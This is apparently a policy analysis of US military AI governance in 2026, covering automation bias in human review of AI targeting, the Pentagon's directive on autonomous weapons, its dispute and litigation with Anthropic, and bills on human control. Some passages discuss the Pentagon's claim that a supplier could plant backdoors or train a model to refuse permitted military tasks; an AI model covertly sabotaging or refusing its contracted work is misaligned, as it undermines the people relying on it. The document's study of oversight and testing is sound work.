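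More time helps reviewers only if they still expect to find errors. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a wary reviewer catches 60, leaving 40. A better model then cuts the wrong targets to 20, but the reviewer, who now trusts it, catches only two, leaving 18. The strikes are safer, but the human check has become almost worthless because it catches 10% of the errors instead of 60%. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every target.

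### What improved checking

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT advice, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. The light reflected the average rating from three AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who did not see this information, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

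A targeting system could use a similar light to direct reviewers' limited time to doubtful cases. This would help only if the second set of models made different mistakes from the first. If all the models relied on the same outdated map, the light would probably still be green.

A general warning that the AI could err had less effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people sorted images of cells by colour, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People who were warned got 32% of these images wrong, compared with 35% for those who were not warned and 4% for those working without AI. In the second phase, the warned group got 15% wrong and the unwarned group 24%.

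The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing users the reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This suggests that reviewers should be able to open the original evidence quickly, for example by going from a proposed target to the drone video in one click.

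Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar methods reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only when the person has solid evidence for the decision.

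The results on training are mixed. The physicians were still misled by AI errors after twenty hours of AI lessons, while the cadets did comparatively well, though it is unclear why. The cadets' response to information about testing is the most useful finding to follow up, because commanders could easily tell operators how often a system had been wrong in trials, and in what conditions.

The Cove proposes further procedures for Australian units. A second officer would have to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. Staff would flag any recommendation from a recently updated model. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The last proposal is the most promising because it addresses the weakness that separated Holbrook's participants from the cadets. A second officer who reads the same screen adds much less. The Cove offers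 these procedures as drafts for units to try and reports no results.

None of these experiments tested targeting staff who had worked with a system for weeks, on real intelligence, against an enemy trying to deceive them. Armed forces also do not appear to have published how often reviewers in combat overrule AI, or how often they are right to do so. A method from airport security could fill part of this gap. Airports insert images of fake weapons among those of real bags and count how many the screeners find. A command could do the same in exercises by adding known civilian sites to the target list and measuring the share that reviewers catch with each review time, display and training course.

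### A directive written for weapons

The Directive deals with the risk that a weapon will attack something its operators did not intend. Software like Maven creates a different risk, that operators will deliberately attack the wrong target because they believed a mistaken recommendation.

For example, the software might mark a warehouse full of furniture as a missile store. An analyst approves the target after 20 seconds, a commander agrees, and a pilot drops a guided bomb on the coordinates. Because a person selected the target, the bomb is at most a semi-autonomous weapon under the 2023 Directive and is exempt from senior review. Engineers have tested the bomb thoroughly and found that it hits the coordinates it receives. But no one tested the targeting software under the Directive, because the software is not a weapon.

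The 2023 Directive thus relies on people to select targets but does not regulate how they do it. A bomb is classified the same way whether a person analyzed the target for two days or selected it with a single click. A major change to the algorithms in an approved autonomous weapon can require a new senior review, but the Pentagon can replace the model that produces a target list without one.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, the Pentagon's 2020 principles cover all of its AI, and Congress has ordered an assessment of major systems by 2028. But none of these sets a minimum amount of evidence or time that a reviewer must have. A House proposal for the fiscal 2027 NDAA would direct the Pentagon to cover software that recommends or materially influences the use of force.

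Deciding where such coverage should stop is hard. Weather forecasts and spreadsheets of fuel supplies influence air strikes, but requiring three senior officials to approve them would be excessive. A narrower rule would cover software that identifies a target, matches a weapon to it or estimates the civilian harm. For that software, the Pentagon could borrow a requirement from the Directive's second senior review, which calls for demonstrations with the actual displays, training and tactics. Testers would plant errors in a list of targets and count how many a trained reviewer found in the time a real operation would allow.

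## The Pentagon's 2026 change of policy and its dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders made speed the top priority of their AI policy. The 2023 Directive stayed in force, but the leaders set out to remove the limits that suppliers placed on their software, proposed sharply cutting the budget of the office that oversees weapons tests, and announced a new command for drones. In June President Trump ordered them to update the Directive.

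### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials a six-page AI strategy for the department (Department of War, 2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to lead the change. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a kind of software that the 2023 Directive hardly covers.

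Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He did not define the word or put a limit on the risk. His ranking covers both programs that fill in travel claims and software that proposes targets. It is sensible for travel claims, where mistakes do little harm and delay wastes everyone's time. When software proposes targets, a mistake can kill civilians, and the harm from waiting depends on what the enemy does in the meantime.

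Four of his orders affect testing and control:

- The Pentagon should deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must "eliminate blockers" in a list of areas that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean clearing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit" rapid fielding, which suggests that Hegseth saw the tests themselves as an obstacle.
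- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Within 180 days, which meant by 8 July, every contract for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language.

Read literally, the memorandum's third order lets the board waive the Directive's senior review and most of its testing rules, because these are department policy and not statute. But the 2023 Directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive senior review, and Pentagon lawyers would probably follow that more specific rule. Who grants a waiver matters because Congress asked for notice of the Deputy Secretary's waivers and did not mention a board. There is no public sign that the board has tried to waive a weapon's review.

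The fourth order led to a public dispute. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". No US statute forbids autonomous weapons, so a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" allows its model to be used in them.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The argument with Anthropic had begun the previous autumn. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed history of it. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance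 of Americans. The Pentagon knew about these prohibitions when it gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March.

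Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It objected to autonomous warfare because it did not think, based on Claude's training and tests, that the model could do the job safely, and a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". This second objection is to current law, and a more capable model would strengthen it.

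Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

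There are good arguments for the Pentagon's principle that a supplier may not set military policy. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A force that buys from ten companies cannot easily fight under ten sets of terms. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is also imprecise, and a company might think it covers a ship's automatic gun, which the Directive exempts from senior review. Michael also said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their limits if the department telephoned for permission when it needed one. Nobody could make that call in the ninety seconds a ship has to stop a low-flying missile, although a language model would be an unusual choice for that job.

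But limiting how a product may be used is different from having a veto over operations. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael cited an occasion when an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Nobody in the later court cases disputed that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and the cases were about what else it could do.

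### The ban and the supply chain designation

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

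The formal decisions were narrower. In two letters dated 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told all Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

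Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, after the designation, he emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

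The Pentagon was at war with Iran by then, and according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Claude was part of its Maven targeting system. The phase-out let the military keep using a model that its leaders had just called an unacceptable risk. Continued use is defensible as a practical compromise, because removing software in the middle of a campaign is also dangerous, but it weakens the claim that Anthropic might sabotage the model at any moment.

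### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each statute has its own route for legal challenges. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* explains that the preliminary injunction Anthropic won in California gave the company's customers only limited help, because it did not cover the second designation and defence contractors still had duties under it.

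| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| What Anthropic challenged | The President's order, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic in March | No stay of the designation, 8 April |
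| Decision | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the 2010 statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael's fear of remote interference had no technical basis in the record, since Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied on its loss of trust in the company.

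The appeals court had already signalled a different approach in April, when the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war (Clearinghouse case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

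The two courts applied different statutes, and their views of the technology conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic cannot access or change a deployed model, but it trains every new one and could in principle train a future Claude to refuse certain military work. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Any supplier could train a model to refuse work in this way, however, so the case depends on whether a company that openly states its limits deserves less trust than one that states none. It could equally deserve more, because a saboteur would have little reason to announce its objections in a contract negotiation.

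On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a blog post, quotes Anthropic's warning in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By mid-November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts deny most rehearing requests.

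Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' defence work. Lin rejected the wider measures, including the ban on unrelated business. The government has acted inconsistently. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports in the California record.

### The rival suppliers

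OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The California judgment does not set out the terms and mentions only a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on. Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, but his opinion is weak evidence of how well it works because he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon also planned to use Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on both classified and unclassified networks.

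Hegseth's January order makes "any lawful use" the standard for all suppliers. Suppliers can still ask for additional clauses, but the effect of these would depend heavily on their wording. If the Pentagon promised only to follow its own policy on autonomous weapons, it could rewrite that policy whenever it liked. A promise to follow the policy as it stood on the day of signing would still apply after a rewrite. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, so opinion inside the rival companies was not uniform.

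### How a contract limit differs from a law

Anthropic's policy was, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". If a unit had connected Claude to a drone in 2025 and let it choose and attack targets alone, Anthropic would have learned of this only from a leak, a news report or a contractor, because it could not see the prompts. It could then have complained, refused to supply the next model or gone to court, but it could not have switched off the model the unit already had. Its military customers often reached Claude through another company's platform, so its first complaint might have gone to that company. Anyone the drone attacked would have had no rights under the contract.

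If the unit replaced Claude with a model whose maker accepted "any lawful use", the contract limit would no longer apply, even though the drone and the mission were the same. A statute still would, because it can regulate the use itself, whichever company supplies the model.

| | Limit in one supplier's contract | The 2023 Directive | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | That supplier's product | The Pentagon's weapons, but little targeting software | Whatever Congress chooses |
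| Who can enforce it | The supplier, if it finds out | The Pentagon's own chain of command | The chain of command, Congress through hearings and funding, and sometimes the courts |
| Who can remove it | The two parties, or the Pentagon by changing supplier | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Congress |

A statute is no guarantee either, because much of what the military does is secret and American courts often refuse to hear cases about it. But soldiers and officials must obey the law even when nobody outside is watching, and an inspector general, unlike a supplier, can demand the records.

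Contract limits have the practical advantage that a company can adopt them quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic's clause was stricter than any American rule on autonomous weapons, since the Directive allows such weapons after senior review. Anthropic had also trained the model and knew its weaknesses better than most legislators could. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to ask suppliers what their models cannot do reliably, and to test their answers, whether or not it lets them set the rules.

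### Memorandum 11

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, turned parts of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

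This demand is reasonable if it concerns remote off switches, since no army wants its software to stop because of a billing dispute. It also protects a kind of control that matters under the Directive, because a commander cannot supervise a system that someone else can change overnight. It is less clear whether a usage policy counts as a capability to "prevent use". Anthropic's policy had no technical means of enforcement, but a contract that forbids a use could prevent it if the Pentagon honors the contract.

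The President also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That interpretation fits the events of the spring, but the order's text does not mention usage limits. A company that only asked for a limit in negotiations could fairly argue that it had done nothing inconsistent with the policy.

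The memorandum does call for rigorous testing and forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". But Anthropic was worried about surveillance that current law permits, so this ban does not address its concern. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving only lip service to civil liberties. Some of the practical parts could still be useful, including a plan for an AI test range and the standard methods for testing AI that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to submit for White House review within 120 days.

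### The rewrite of the Directive

The President gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Three months after that deadline, no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text still applies. What the update will change is not yet known outside the government.

The President's instructions to the drafters require the Pentagon to adopt AI deliberately, its systems to "respect the chain of command", and the update to fit the memorandum's policies. He did not say whether the update should keep senior review or "appropriate levels of human judgment". The emphasis on the chain of command could support a rule that a named commander answers for every autonomous attack, or a decision to move approvals from the three senior officials down to commanders in the field.

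Just Security wanted a modest update, which could state how tightly an operator must define a group of targets for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous. It could also explain how the rules apply to what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Under the present text, a chain of agents could find a target, propose an attack and assign a drone to it, and the drone would still count as an ordinary semi-autonomous weapon because a person clicked once to confirm.

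The memorandum also requires a review of the Directive every year. Regular review is a good idea in principle because the technology changes fast, but it also gives each defence secretary a yearly chance to loosen the rules. Engineers who take four years to develop a munition could have to meet four versions of the standard, which would give them a reason to wait or to design for the weakest version they expect.

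A classified annex to the memorandum was due within the same 90 days. If the annex covers autonomy in weapons, the public Directive might no longer contain the Pentagon's full policy on the subject. The Pentagon would still have to brief the congressional defence committees on any change to the Directive itself.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The 2023 Directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office decides how much testing to repeat when a weapon changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its earlier size, saying some of its work was redundant. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress sets the budget and might not approve the cut.

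The armed services run most trials themselves and could continue to do so if the office were smaller, but there would be less independent checking. A service that has spent billions on a drone wants it to pass. The Director, who reports to the Secretary and to Congress and does not own the programme, can point out flaws in the trials, such as testing only in good weather. With fewer analysts, the office has to choose which programmes to examine closely, and it might not choose a new autonomous weapon with a small budget.

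The January target for new models adds to the testing workload. If four suppliers each released a model every three months, the Pentagon would receive sixteen a year, about one every three weeks, and would have 30 days to deploy each. To complete the roughly 3,000 failure-free trials needed to meet a 1-in-1,000 error threshold in that time, testers would have to run 100 a day. That is feasible for targeting software they can run on recorded images with known answers, but not for a munition that has to fly.

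The Directive still applies under the 30-day target, so an autonomous weapon whose AI changes needs more tests and sometimes a new senior review. The tension between speed and review is greatest for decision-support software, which has no such rule and for which Congress did not require any assessment before 2028.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026 Hegseth reorganised how the Pentagon buys drones by creating a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each of the armed services will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries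 discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Combatant commands normally fight with equipment that the Army, Navy and other services buy for them. The new Autonomous Warfare Command would have "service-like authorities", so it could buy some of its own. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), a lesson he drew from Ukraine, where the side that adapts its drones faster gains an advantage. The team preparing the command, Project Agincourt, is led by Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who had run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth.

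On 30 November the two men set these deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- By 4 December 2026, Project Agincourt sends guidance to the joint force and directs the services on new careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, it confers with Congress about the authorities the command needs.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon sends the President its choice of commander, a four-star officer.
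- By 1 October 2027, the command begins to operate.

A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, but the two officials wrote that if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore give the team much of the command's practical work before Congress creates it, though he cannot delegate a power that only a statute can grant.

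The public accounts of the plan do not name anyone who would approve the command's weapons. The 2023 Directive applies to the command as it does to the rest of the Pentagon, so a weapon that needs senior review must still go to the three senior officials, and a four-star commander cannot sign in their place. Special Operations Command, which has bought some of its own equipment since the 1980s, must also follow the Directive.

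The change would affect weapons that are exempt from senior review. For these, the Directive leaves testing, legal review and the decision that the weapon is exempt to the organisation that acquires it. Today a service usually acquires the weapon and a different command uses it. If the new command receives the same authority, the officers who need a drone next month could also decide whether it is only semi-autonomous and whether it has been tested enough. They would know best how the drone behaves in combat, but they would also have the strongest reasons to field it early.

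Hegseth is shortening other approvals as well. His November guidance on weapons that shoot down drones aims to reform the processes for buying and fielding them, which Vincent (2026) calls historically lengthy in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Many of these weapons defend against equipment under human supervision and would not need senior review anyway. The Patriot missile system belonged to that category in 2003, when its crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

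## The 2026 bills to put human control into law

A defence secretary can rewrite the Directive in a day, and a supplier's limits on its software end with the contract. Between March and July 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced at least six bills that would write such limits into law, which only Congress could then repeal. The Senate Armed Services Committee included some of the same ideas in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House version gives the Pentagon a much looser instruction.

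### The six bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. The first two limits resemble the ones Anthropic had refused to give up.

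Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2 June would regulate uses of AI more than weapons. It would require written approval for each "high-consequence" use.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. Adam Schiff of California followed on 8 June with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote another Senate bill. In the House, Don Beyer of Virginia drafted the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, whose text is dated 15 July.

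The Senate committee finished its draft of the NDAA on 10 June. Congress rarely votes on separate bills of this kind, so a senator who introduces one the week before the draft is finished is partly offering language for the NDAA. This worked for Coons and Reed, since the Arms Control Association found that the committee's provisions largely follow their text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly also got a provision into the draft, meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

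The bills by Kelly, Schiff and Beyer deal most directly with weapons, and they differ on nearly every point.

| | Kelly | Schiff (HALO Act) | Beyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and any Pentagon "artificial intelligence capability" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, rank or attack targets | Any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system |
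| Human role | Commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander has the final judgment and control | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop for lethal use |
| Override | Means to intervene or terminate, where they suit the design | Procedures to stop and disable every function | Someone responsible for terminating each use of force |
| Testing | The Pentagon's chief tester certifies unsupervised weapons | Realistic trials and two senior reviews | No requirement |
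| Records | Targeting data, decision logic, operators' actions | The same, including the designated commander's actions | No requirement |
| Who answers | No named person | The designated commander | The people who authorise, supervise and terminate |
| Exceptions | The bill does not prohibit supervised interceptors | Cyber tools, mines, some fast defences, software that only identifies targets | Missile defence and other interceptors |

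### Which systems the bills would reach

Schiff's bill would not cover Maven. It exempts systems that are not weapons and any system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. If the software marked a furniture warehouse as a missile store and an analyst approved it as a target, neither the HALO Act nor the 2023 Directive would apply to the software.

For weapons, however, the bill goes much further than the Directive because it defines autonomy more broadly. The Directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select *and* engage targets by itself, while the HALO Act requires only that it can identify, select *or* engage them. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on video, and a munition then follows and hits it without further help. The Directive treats this munition as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review. Under the bill, it would apparently be autonomous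 too, because it engages the target alone, and it would lose its exemption, which covers only semi-autonomous weapons that cannot function as autonomous ones.

Under that reading, three senior officials would have to review almost every new AI-guided munition twice. Schiff may not have intended this, because the bill keeps a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which that reading would leave nearly empty.

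Kelly's bill does not define "artificial intelligence capability", so the phrase could cover any Pentagon program that uses AI. Most of the bill's duties concern the use of force, so they would have little effect on payroll software but could greatly affect Maven, which recommends targets. However, several of the design rules mention only "the weapon system", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a program that recommends a strike applies no force that anyone could interrupt.

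Beyer's wording is the hardest to avoid. It covers any use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system, which clearly includes dropping a bomb on coordinates that Maven proposed, even if the bomb contains no AI.

The exceptions in Schiff's bill may also weaken its limits on surveillance. The bill would restrict how the Pentagon uses AI to track people, including a ban on following anyone's location inside the United States without a warrant or similar legal authority. This addresses Anthropic's objection that current law permits too much. But the exceptions exempt "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the same section, and an AI agent that searches commercial location data is arguably such a system. It is very unlikely that Schiff meant to exempt the main kind of software his surveillance rules target, but a court might have to decide what the words allow.

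### Who decides, and who answers

Beyer's bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when someone decides to use a system to kill deliberately. Because of the "or", the Pentagon can choose the least demanding of the three. The requirement also applies to the decision to use the system, which an officer can make long before the weapon finds a target.

The next clause would restrict the use of autonomous weapons more than any other in the three bills. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" with a secondary source or with data not generated exclusively by AI. For targeting software, this resembles the Australian proposal that a legal officer should look for evidence independent of the AI. But an autonomous weapon may select its target after launch, when nobody can verify it. Read literally, Beyer's bill would therefore bar American forces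 for five years from using munitions that search for and select targets on their own, except against incoming weapons.

How well the check worked would depend on what counted as a second source. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If an analyst compares each one with a new drone image and catches 80 of the mistakes, 20 remain. The analyst might catch only five if the second source is a report that someone wrote from the software's output. The Pentagon could claim to have complied in both cases, because a human worked on the report and AI therefore did not "exclusively" generate it. A better clause would require evidence that does not depend on the model's output.

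Schiff's bill requires the Pentagon to identify a designated commander for each engagement, or class of engagements, who is accountable regardless of how much the AI contributed. This commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, which for a drone that belongs to an infantry brigade in the Pacific could be a four-star admiral in Hawaii.

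An admiral cannot consider each shot, but the bill seems to allow her to approve a class of engagements in advance, such as attacks on enemy radars north of a certain river until Friday. But then a captain who knows that refugees have started using the river road would not be the person responsible for the attack. Schiff could have made the officer who orders the launch responsible for the attack, and senior officers responsible for the limits they set.

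The bill also leaves unclear what being accountable would mean if the software failed. It refers to military and international law, under which a criminal conviction generally requires some fault by the commander. If a drone hit a clinic because of an undetected defect, she would probably not be convicted, but she might lose her command, which still gives her a reason to ask for the test results.

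### Tests and records

Kelly's bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding an unsupervised weapon until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified that it was safe and reliable and that it allowed for ultimate human responsibility. Before certification, an independent team would attack the weapon with jamming, false signals and manipulated data. The director would have to publish testing standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines work together.

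Giving this power to an official who is not responsible for the programme makes sense. But Hegseth is shrinking the director's office, and the certification would come only before fielding, when a service may already have spent billions. The HALO Act keeps the Directive's two reviews by senior officials, so those officials could stop a bad design earlier. It also requires a full legal analysis before development, while the 2023 Directive requires a preliminary one.

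Schiff's bill would also change the Directive's exemptions. A supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship or base would need senior review if the area it fires into included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would have to certify that the weapon could tell military targets from civilian ones amid heavy traffic, which is roughly the task the Patriot missile system failed at in 2003.

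A broader exception could undo this. Most of the HALO Act does not apply to fast defences used "exclusively" against incoming missiles, rockets and similar munitions, as long as nobody's death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable. Patriot would probably not qualify, because it can also engage aircraft and its record makes a deadly mistake foreseeable. The exception also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" separately. Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but the words could also mean the drones themselves.

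The testing section applies even to weapons that qualify for these exceptions. Testers would have to include realistic civilian activity in their trials. They "may" also check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. This optional check is the only provision in the three bills that would test the human reviewer for something like automation bias.

Both Senate bills would require records detailed enough to reconstruct an attack and would create a central repository of incidents. Kelly's version is especially useful because its repository would include near misses, along with cases in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". If an analyst rejected a proposed target because the supposed missile store was a furniture warehouse, the Pentagon would record the event.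 It could then begin to count how many errors reviewers catch, although nobody would report the mistakes that reviewers never noticed.

Kelly wants to model the repository on aviation safety reporting, which depends on people admitting mistakes. His bill would also let operators report concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal and require a classified briefing to Congress at least twice a year. Schiff would require reports on significant operations every six months, with a detailed account of critical incidents, including any that killed or injured civilians. None of the reporting duties that Congress imposed on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025 requires such an account.

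### The Senate committee's framework

The committee reported its draft, U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June. Section 1653 sets requirements for human oversight of the use of force, section 1647 covers policy on autonomous weapons and the purchase of AI, and section 1651 covers guidance and prohibited uses.

The committee's framework calls for human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way for people to intervene or stop an attack, and fail-safe manual control. It would also require data for monitoring the systems, records of how they select targets, test criteria and a repository of incidents. The uses it bans include deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

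Several of these provisions correspond to weaknesses in the Pentagon's current rules. The 2023 Directive requires an override that works in time only for operator-supervised weapons. A statute that required a means of termination more widely would be a significant change, provided designers could not opt out. Test criteria could define the Directive's "sufficient confidence", which has no threshold. Targeting records would help investigators work out whether the error behind a wrong strike began with the sensor, the model or the person who approved it.

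The committee's framework would allow the military to use autonomous weapons, such as drones that find and attack targets on their own, if it met certain conditions and kept records. The Arms Control Association describes the framework as largely endorsing the Pentagon's adoption of these weapons, and quotes its call to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Other sections of the Senate draft would support human oversight less directly. One would provide for an assessment of how AI affects the skills troops retain, which matters because an operator who never identifies targets by hand may lose the ability to spot the machine's mistakes. Another would set security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents. The draft also proposed a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command" more than three months before Hegseth announced his Autonomous Warfare Command.

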